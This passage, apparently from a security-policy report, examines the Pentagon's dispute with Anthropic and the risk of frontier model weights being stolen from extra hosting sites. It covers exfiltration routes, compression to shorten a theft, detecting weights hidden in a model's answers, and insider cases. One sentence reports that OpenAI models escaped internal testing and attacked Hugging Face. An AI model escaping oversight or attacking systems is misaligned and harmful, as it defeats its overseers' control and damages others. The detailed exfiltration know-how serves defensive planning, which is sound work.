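The appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, found sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude in Pentagon systems as a national security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).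 The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Whether the vendor has a veto

Much of the government's argument was about continuity. A military that builds a model into its operations doesn't want the vendor to halt an operation partway through because the vendor disapproves of it. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. In a statement published by the institute, its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In San Francisco, a government lawyer went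 further and claimed that Anthropic could "sabotage or subvert IT systems", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the case.

Ramasamy denied this under oath, writing that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'." He added that the company's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a model during an operation, and cannot see what military users type. Anthropic told the appeals court much the same in April.

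The evidence suggests that Anthropic could not have switched Claude off from its own offices. Ramasamy works for the company and had a strong incentive to play down its power, but the statement is specific and lying in it would be a crime. The government and Amazon run the systems and were well placed to produce evidence of a remote login if there had been one. The denial also fits how an air-gapped machine works.

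A vendor can still influence a model it can't reach. The refusals it trained into the model are part of the weights. An update could change the model's behaviour, although the government can test it first. The vendor can also stop sending updates. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Proof that there is no kill switch doesn't resolve either worry. But both apply equally to OpenAI's and Google's models, so they are a weak reason for excluding only Anthropic's.

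OpenAI's cloud-only agreement seems to leave the vendor with more control than Ramasamy described, since the company says it can run and update its classifiers. Tillipman asks which contract term would prevail if a classifier blocked a lawful request, and the published parts of the contract don't settle the question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

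In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a Pentagon request for "minimal refusal rates" in a released contract document. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation within hours.

### Continuity for the customer, no control for the developer

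If Ramasamy is right, the lack of a remote connection gave the Pentagon very good continuity, but it also meant that Anthropic couldn't have stopped a use it had forbidden, or even known about it.

Contracts fill this gap poorly. Tillipman argues that a vendor can enforce its limits only as far as the technical controls it keeps after installation allow. Under ordinary American procurement rules, a contractor that objects usually has to keep working and claim money later. The AI agreements are reportedly "other transactions", a flexible type of contract outside most of those rules, so the developer has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches users through a company such as Palantir, some of the terms may be in a contract between the developer and that company, which the government never signed.

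Events after February partly support this. The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations against Iran after Hegseth announced the designation. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. On 10 September, 195 days after the designation, the Pentagon was still using Claude for some classified work. In June, by contrast, users of the ordinary service lost Fable 5 in a single evening.

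The comparison has a weakness, because Anthropic never tried to withdraw. It had offered to help with the handover, and the Pentagon was the side that wanted to leave. What happens when a developer wants its model off a classified network and the government refuses remains untested. A developer should assume that it would lose, and decide before delivery which version it is willing to lose sight of. (Deleting the weights once a customer has finished with them is a separate problem.)

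### From one supplier to several

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He told reporters in September that even without the dispute, the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to supply AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. An eighth company joined later. The stated aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier that is too hard to replace.

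Although there were seven agreements, the Pentagon was probably choosing among only three developers for the hardest tasks: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. xAI's Grok competes directly with OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft mainly sell cloud services that carry other companies' models, Nvidia is best known for chips, and Reflection is a young company that builds open-weight models.

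Michael said on 10 September that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that Michael also said the work in Maven had moved months earlier. He didn't explain whether the 90% measured systems, users, volume of work or something else, and the last tenth of a migration is often the hardest. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, although the reports they cite about difficulty in removing Claude date from March. Michael's figure is more recent than those reports, but he is the official responsible for the move.

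The gain from having several suppliers can be large. Suppose that each developer has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and that these events are independent. With one supplier, the Pentagon has a 5% chance of losing its only model. With three, the chance of losing them all is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 1 in 8,000

The real figure is worse, because the same cause can affect several developers. They might reject the same contract term or run their models in the same classified cloud. The Pentagon also had to adapt its software to the new models after the dispute began, which is probably one reason leaving took more than six months.

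More suppliers also mean more weights to guard. Suppose that each model runs on a Secret and a Top Secret network, with a main site and a backup site for each:

1 developer × 2 networks × 2 sites = 4 copies

3 developers × 2 networks × 2 sites = 12 copies

The extra eight copies make the sites more valuable targets, because a spy who gets into a classified cloud that carries all three models could leave with the work of three companies instead of one. Each developer still has four copies, so none is directly more exposed than before. A government can reduce the potential loss from a single break-in by storing each developer's weights separately, with different administrators and keys, but it then needs more cleared staff.

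Holding frontier weights from two developers and using an open-weight model as the third choice would reduce the risk from theft, since a thief gains nothing by stealing weights that are already public. The open-weight model need not be Chinese, because Reflection is on the list.

### How safe the weights are inside

Classified sites protect weights better than ordinary commercial data centres in several ways. They have armed guards and locked rooms, and they search for hidden electronics. Their administrators have passed much deeper background checks than a normal employer could carry out. Most importantly, an attacker on the internet has no route in. RAND lists storing weights on a completely isolated network among its measures for SL5, while public estimates put the developers at around SL3.

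A model on a classified network can be isolated from the internet but still reachable from the rest of that network. The Pentagon's main Secret network, for example, is separate from the internet but connects bases around the world and has a very large number of users. RAND's measure is about isolating the weights themselves, so a site meets it only if the machines that store them are also cut off from the rest of the classified network. Since a running model has to answer users, the practical version is to let text through to the machines that run it and block every other route. A developer should ask for a diagram that shows this before it accepts a claim that the site is "air-gapped".

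Clearances also have limits. A clearance shows that investigators found nothing disqualifying when they looked, and cleared staff have leaked secrets many times. Around four million Americans held one at the last public counts, but most of them will never be near a model's weights. The useful figure is how many administrators at a given site can copy the weights without anyone else's help. If 40 can, requiring two people to approve each copy will improve security more than further vetting.

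Slow patching is the main technical weakness. Attackers keep finding flaws in the serving code, drivers and operating systems around a model, and on a classified network each fix has to pass the approval process before anyone can install it. Suppose that a serious flaw becomes public every 30 days on average, and that a fix takes 45 days to arrive. At any moment the site will then have, on average:

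45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 known, serious, unpatched flaws

A faster, five-day process for urgent fixes would cut this to about 0.17. The air gap keeps most outsiders from exploiting such flaws, but it doesn't stop an insider, or somebody who slips malicious code into a file that staff carry in. A flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator is especially dangerous, because it could let any of the thousands of people with access to the model reach the weights.

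The same approval process delays new models and features. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official was talking about the unclassified GenAI.mil, which offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox, so the difference may have come from those missing features rather than the model. Staff who find the approved system that much slower will be tempted to work outside it, and an agency that considers only the theft of weights would miss that risk.

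A well-run classified site probably protects weights from outside hackers better than the developer's own data centres do. It is less clear whether it protects them better from insiders, and the developer has little chance of checking, because its inspectors need clearances and the host's logs are secret. Foreign intelligence services were also targeting these sites long before any of them held a model. A developer that agrees to an installation should therefore get the government to commit in writing to cap the number of copies, require two people to approve each one, install urgent patches by a set deadline, and promptly tell at least one cleared person at the company about any suspected theft.

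## Estimating how much theft risk each further site adds

Written commitments like these reduce the risk at one site. The developer also has to judge how much that site adds to the overall risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy, from any site. Nobody can measure this risk precisely, but a simple model shows which differences between sites matter most.

### The chance of at least one theft

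Let pᵢ be the chance that somebody steals the weights from site i within a year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − pᵢ. If thefts at different sites are independent, multiplying these terms gives the chance that every site gets through the year untouched. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Take three sites, each with an illustrative risk of 1% a year:

1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297 = 2.97%

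A fourth site at 1% would raise the total to 3.94%. A fourth site at 5% raises it much more:

1 − 0.99³ × 0.95 ≈ 0.078 = 7.8%

The weak site now adds more risk than the other three together, so it is the best place to spend money. Cutting its risk from 5% to 2% would lower the total to 4.9%, while making one of the strong sites perfectly secure would lower it only to 6.9%.

Real values of pᵢ are hard to find. RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each type of attack is for each grade of attacker, but the scores apply to a single operation, usually against an average technology company with basic security. The yearly risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each operation against a site has a 1% chance of success and attackers mount five in a year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

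A developer can compare the theft risk at different sites more reliably than it can estimate the risk at any one of them. When the risks are small, a site where theft is five times as likely adds about five times as much to the total risk, whatever the actual probabilities are.

### Shared flaws and thieves who choose

Theft risks at real sites are correlated, because the sites often run the same serving software, buy from the same suppliers and use the same contractors. RAND cites a 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, which gave the hacking group Lapsus$ access to 366 companies. A similar breach could expose every site that holds a model's weights.

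Shared flaws make a split key much less safe, but they lower the total risk that a whole copy is stolen, if each site's own risk stays the same. A thief who has one copy gains little from three more, so a flaw that exposes four sites is hardly worse than a flaw that exposes one. A new site that runs the same well-tested system as the others therefore adds less risk than an equally secure site with different weaknesses.

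The formula also treats thefts as if they hit sites at random, but a capable intelligence service would compare the sites and attack the easiest. In the extreme case, one thief makes one attempt a year and always picks the weakest site. A fourth site then adds no risk unless it is weaker than the others, in which case the yearly risk for the whole system is the chance that an attempt on that site succeeds.

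| Assumption | Three sites at 1% | With a fourth at 1% | With a fourth at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts are independent | 2.97% | 3.94% | 7.8% |
| A shared flaw accounts for 0.5 percentage points of each site's risk | 1.99% | 2.48% | 6.4% |
| One thief makes one attempt a year at the weakest site | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The strong fourth site adds zero to one percentage point of theft risk, depending on the assumption. The weak one adds four to five points under every assumption, so a developer can refuse a weak site without first determining how thieves behave.

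It would be unwise to assume that a well-protected further site adds no risk. Thieves don't always know which site is weakest, and they may have a way into a strong one, such as a contact on its staff.

A new site can also make existing sites less secure. If a ministry's engineers log in to the developer's network to fetch updates, someone who breaks into the ministry may be able to use the same connection to reach the developer. The formula leaves out this added risk if the developer's own sites keep their old values. Delivering updates by courier or over a one-way link avoids the problem.

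### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND groups 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, into nine families. Attackers have already used most of these vectors against other targets. RAND doesn't sort the vectors by whether more sites make them more dangerous, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each family works.

| Family | Vectors | Example | Does it grow with the number of sites? |
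|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated | Partly; each site patches at its own pace, but a flaw unknown to the vendor may work everywhere |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Yes, with the number of administrators |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption | Little, if all sites use the same system |
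| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | Yes, directly |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Imitating a model through its answers | Little, if the model is already on public sale |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Getting malware across an air gap | Yes, with each building and network |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in | Yes, with each building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery | Only if the site brings new suppliers |
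| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening staff | Yes, with the number of people and organisations |

The families marked with a plain "yes" contain 22 of the 38 vectors. This count doesn't measure how likely each attack is, but it shows why a firewall alone can't make an extra site safe. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one family don't make up for weak defenses against another.

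One of the vectors is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND's examples come from ordinary organisations. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on a laptop that was stolen. At Uber, attackers found user data in backups that the company guarded less carefully than its main systems. An escrow deposit or a backup site is a deliberate extra copy of this sort. Accidental copies, such as those left on the drive that carried the weights to the site or on the server where engineers tested them, are easier to overlook.

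Air-gapped networks are also not fully isolated. RAND cites the security firm ESET, which counted 17 malware families discovered over 15 years that used USB devices to get into such networks. One of RAND's experts said that unintended communication with the outside occurs about 300 times a year on classified networks that test for it automatically. Most of these events are probably harmless mistakes, but an attacker can wait for one to exploit.

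For a sovereign copy, the risk from the host government may be the hardest to estimate. RAND's list includes military takeover and access that an organisation's own leaders approve, often in secret. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Guards can't protect the weights if they take orders from whoever is stealing them. A developer therefore has to consider what both the present government and its successor might do with the weights.

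### Limits on outbound data

A cap on outgoing traffic is one of the few defences whose effect anyone can calculate. If all the traffic from a server holding a one-terabyte model has to pass through a link that carries one megabit a second, copying the weights out takes:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

That assumes the thief uses the whole link, which would leave nothing for legitimate users and soon attract attention. But a thief who first compresses the file tenfold needs only about nine days.

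How low the cap can go depends on what legitimate users need. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that somebody who receives ten pages of text a day uses 240,000 bits. For a ministry with 10,000 such users, that makes:

10,000 × 240,000 bits = 2,400,000,000 bits a day

At this rate, copying out the one-terabyte file would take more than nine years, or about 11 months with tenfold compression. The ministry would need a cap somewhat above this rate to allow for busy days, and one much higher if its staff run agents. The cap could still be far lower than that of a public service with millions of users. In this respect a small extra site can be safer than the developer's own data centres.

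Sound and video undo much of this advantage. By the same estimates, a user who also receives an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video each day needs 9.2 billion bits, more than 38,000 times as many as a text-only user. A customer who wants a model for reading documents should therefore accept a site that sends out only text. If the customer also needs video, separate machines can produce it, so the servers with the weights never need a fast link to the outside.

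RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and did almost no harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different sites in mind, since a cap that a ministry would never notice could severely disrupt a public video service.

### How much compression helps a thief

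Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by a factor of four at most. They can't go much further because the compressed model still has to work well and answer quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could shrink two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family this way. They compressed each model to several sizes, repaired each compressed version and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

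| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Exam score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost only 1.6 points when compressed by a factor of about 14 (the paper calls this 16). Repairing the compressed model took further training on one billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed file.

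The model with seven billion weights did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression, but it also received only a twentieth as much repair training. The two sets of results therefore can't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

The study suggests that they may be easier to compress, and that a thief might shrink a model with 70 billion weights by a factor of 160. This figure deserves much less confidence, because it rests on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and nobody tested the restored model on any task.

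These ratios also start from 16 bits per weight, whereas the one-terabyte file in the earlier example already uses eight. Going from eight bits to 1.15 would shrink the file sevenfold and cut the 93 days to about 13. A tenfold reduction would require 0.8 bits per weight, which is between the level that slightly damaged the smaller model and the level that damaged it more seriously. Frontier models are more than a hundred times larger than either model in the table, so one to two weeks is a planning figure for defenders rather than a measurement.

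Compression helps a thief in another way, because a shorter theft gives defenders fewer chances to notice it. If they have a 1% chance of spotting the theft on any given day, the chance that they catch it before it finishes is:

93 days: 1 − 0.99⁹³ ≈ 61%

9 days: 1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 9%

Raising the daily chance of detection to 10% brings the chance over nine days back to about 61%. Better monitoring can therefore offset the effect of compression, but making the weights harder to compress doesn't achieve much. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the thief's cost rose by only 3% to 10%. They found watermarks more promising, but these help trace a stolen copy and don't prevent the theft.

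### Checking answers for hidden data

A traffic cap limits how much data leaves, regardless of what the data is. A thief who controls the server could therefore hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

Rerunning a prompt can reveal data hidden in a model's answer because answers are much more predictable than they seem. The model chooses each fragment of text partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. With the same prompt and seed, the model should write almost exactly the same answer again. Rounding differences between runs could change the choice for only about 2% of fragments, and hidden data would force the answer to differ in other places.

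A trusted machine logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate server runs a random sample of them through its own copy of the model and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have chosen. Checking an answer takes less time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once. The server doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

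The researchers tested the method on two Llama and two Qwen open-weight models, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations. On the largest model, a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry data, so a theft that could otherwise have taken about a day would take more than 200 days.

False alarms are harder to judge because the paper gives two rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. For every million fragments checked, the first rate could mean up to 10,000 false flags, and the second would mean 100. A security team could tolerate 100, but it would need a good way to combine 10,000 before anyone looked at them.

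The check works well alongside a traffic cap. If compression has cut a theft to nine days, a 200-fold slowdown stretches it to about five years. This assumes that the logs are complete, that the thief can't tamper with the seeds or predict which answers the server will check, and that the weights have no other way out. The checking server also has to be trustworthy, and it holds another copy of the weights that somebody has to guard.

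These conditions are easier to meet in the developer's own data centre than at a customer's site. A ministry that hosts a model probably also controls the logs and the checking server, so the check protects the developer from outsiders who break into the ministry but not from the ministry itself. The developer could run the checks instead, but it would see the ministry's prompts. Many customers ask for local hosting to avoid that.

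### When the weights leave on a drive

None of this affects a person who removes a drive. Somebody who takes ten minutes to carry a one-terabyte drive out of the building moves the weights at:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 13 gigabits a second

That is more than 13,000 times the one-megabit cap, and the drive bypasses the monitored link. Both the compression study and the answer-checking study explicitly exclude this kind of theft.

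The gap matters most at disconnected sites, because they have the strictest possible limit on network traffic and theft by hand makes up a larger share of the remaining risk. The basic defence is to encrypt every drive and keep the keys in separate hardware. The site should also disable spare ports and destroy failed drives itself, even though manufacturers often expect customers to return them under warranty. RAND cites several companies that threw away drives without properly destroying the data. These measures do little to stop theft by an administrator of the running model.

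### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's count of one or two leaked models is compatible with this finding, because Meta and Mistral had already given those weights to outsiders and, as far as is known, the leaks came from recipients rather than break-ins.

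No confirmed theft appears to have become public in 2026 either, although there were serious security incidents. The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April could use the models but didn't have the weights. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack, and describes the models as having escaped from internal testing. That isn't necessarily a theft of weights, because a model can attack other systems over a network while its weights stay where they are.

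A record with no known thefts is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that five developers have each held valuable weights for three years, which makes 15 developer-years without a known theft. If the true risk were 1% a year for each developer, the chance of such a record would be 86%. At 5% a year the chance would be 46%, and at about 18% a year it would be 5%. The record therefore makes very high risks unlikely, but a developer can't use it to determine whether its own risk is 1% or 5%.

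The record also covers only thefts that somebody noticed and disclosed. Copying is easy to miss, and victims have commercial reasons to stay quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

### What stolen weights are worth

Some people doubt that a theft would do much harm, since there are easier ways to get a similar model. One is distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that six companies based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Developers may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily. But Martindale (2026) points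 out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that rivals can also buy conversations other people have had with a model, which is much harder to prevent. A company that can do this has less reason to steal the weights.

A rival that can distill a model still has some reason to steal its weights. Distilled models usually perform much worse than the original, as Brown and colleagues note, and making one takes chips and people who know how to train a model. A criminal group with neither could still run stolen weights on rented machines. Stolen weights would also make distillation easier, because the developer could not limit queries or close the account. The distillation campaigns are better evidence that rivals badly want these models than that they would ignore a poorly guarded copy.

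A theft may also matter less because open-weight models catch up quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading closed models less than a year ahead, so a thief who steals a closed model that is already publicly available gains months at most before a similar one is free.

Those months can matter a great deal when a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, because defenders need time to use it and fix what it finds, and a thief with an unrestricted copy could exploit the flaws before they are fixed. A stolen model may also be more dangerous than an open one of equal ability, because its developer may have relied on filters outside the weights instead of removing harmful material from the training data, as developers that plan to publish their weights can do. The gap of some months applies to public models, and models that developers use only internally may be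 further ahead, so stealing one could give a thief a longer lead.

Stolen weights lose value with time. Rinberg and colleagues note that if a leak takes months or years, the model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. This is the main argument for slowing thefts down, but it doesn't apply to somebody who leaves with the weights on a drive. An intruder who stays hidden can also wait for the next version, and RAND says most advanced attackers remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

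*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes the much larger claim that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". This is hard to reconcile with the fact that open models trail the frontier by less than a year. Stealing one model already on sale would more plausibly save a rival some months and a large training bill. To gain years, the thief would probably need to steal repeatedly, or take an internal model far ahead of anything on sale.

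A copy's lead over open models makes it useful to the customer and accounts for most of its value to a thief. In the earlier example of yearly deliveries and a six-month lead, the copy is ahead for only half of each year, and a thief who took it in the other half would get little that wasn't already free. The 5% site therefore adds about 4.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a theft, but only about 2.4 points to the chance of losing weights that are still ahead. If the developer delivered a new version every three months, the copy would always be ahead and the full 4.8 points would apply.

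A copy can remain worth stealing even after open models have overtaken it, as long as the developer still serves the same version to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Stolen weights would work better than a similar model, because they are the same model. A thief could search in private for ways around its trained refusals, without the risk of losing an account, and then use them against the live service.

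## What insider cases show about the people who hold copies

Insiders already have legitimate access, so they don't need most of the attacks on RAND's list. Every new site adds insiders, such as administrators, engineers who install updates and contractors who repair the machines. No public case involves an employee of a frontier developer taking its weights, so developers have to learn from similar cases. The closest are two leaks of weights by people who had legitimately received a copy, followed by thefts of other secrets from AI companies. Leaks by government staff with security clearances seem more remote, although one looks more like a theft of weights than anything that has happened inside an AI company.

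### Leaks by recipients

Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023. Researchers applied for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case under a noncommercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file also pass it on. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Meta published the weights of the next version openly that July.

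The second leak came from a paying customer. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most tests, and that in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that it was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He did not name the customer, and there has been no report of a lawsuit.

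The employee had a compressed (and watermarked) version of a model with 70 billion weights. At five bits per weight, it would fill:

70,000,000,000 weights × 5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 44 gigabytes

That fits on a cheap USB stick. The employee apparently wasn't paid for the leak or working for a foreign government, and anyone running a background check would have had little reason to flag enthusiasm.

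The Miqu leak is the best available evidence about banks or ministries that hold their own copies, because the leaker worked for a customer, whose staff Mistral did not control. But it is only one case, and the model wasn't closely guarded. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly" to its first customers. LLaMA is weaker evidence, since Meta gave the files to many researchers and checked their identities but didn't check how they stored the files. Both cases suggest that recipients will leak weights if they get them as ordinary files. A customer with a strict contract and only a few administrators would probably protect them better.

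### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an AI company's employee. Ding wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres, so he had permission to read confidential material about them.

Google had many of the defences that a careful company would choose. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the company logged certain data transfers, required two-factor logins, limited network access from China, and restricted the secrets to staff who needed them, including Ding. For almost a year from May 2022, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account.

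Google first caught Ding uploading files in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement on 8 December.

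Google found the rest by luck. The Wire China reports that Google's security staff received a tip on 29 December that Ding had been pitching his own start-up to investors in Beijing. They searched his activity logs only after the tip, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. They also checked the cameras, and Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. Google compared badge records with login locations to spot intruders, so the colleague's favour also made that check unreliable.

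In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge saw no sign that Ding's associates in China were connected to the government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

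That description should worry a security team more than it reassures one, because the feeble theft worked for a year and a half.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000. Ding was appealing as of October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). That month the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

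Ding took documents about chips and data centres, and no weights. The difference in size is enormous. Prosecutors showed the jury evidence of more than 2,000 stolen pages. Using the estimate of Brown and colleagues that ten pages of text take up 240,000 bits:

2,000 pages × 24,000 bits = 48,000,000 bits = 6 megabytes

A one-terabyte model is more than 160,000 times the estimated size of the files Ding took. The estimate leaves out diagrams, but including them would not make the files nearly as large as the model. An alarm that sounds whenever an employee uploads more than ten gigabytes in a day would not have caught Ding, but it would catch someone who tried to upload weights all at once. The case is therefore good evidence that authorised staff steal and that companies notice late, but removing a model over the network would have been harder for him than removing these files.

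### Other incidents at AI companies

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model to a personal device shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that he had admitted it when confronted. xAI says it found the copying in its logs within three weeks. If so, its monitoring worked much faster than Google's, but still too slowly to stop the files from leaving.

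xAI then sued OpenAI as well, and lost. Judge Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon in San Francisco, dismissed that suit for good in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found no adequate claim that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she regarded the questions it asked him as a routine part of hiring. The ruling left open whether Li took anything, so the claims against him remain allegations.

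The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 began with a contractor. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it to a limited group for defensive security work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Some of what the group knew about Anthropic's practices came from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

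In Anthropic's later account, contractors obtained a key through a flaw in a data collection platform. This differs from the press version but is compatible with it, because a user needs both an address to send a request to and a key to get it accepted. At the time, the company told Euronews that it had no evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of another company, who thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was that a group of hobbyists had gained access.

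The distinction between using a model and holding its weights matters for the number of people a developer has to trust. Thousands of people can use a model while only a few dozen administer the machines. Suppose that one person in a thousand would abuse their access in a given year (an illustrative figure) and that they act independently:

5,000 users: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

40 administrators: 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 4%

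Abuse by a user is close to certain, but the developer can respond by closing the account. The developer can't reverse abuse by an administrator, though such abuse is much less likely.

### Leaks by cleared staff

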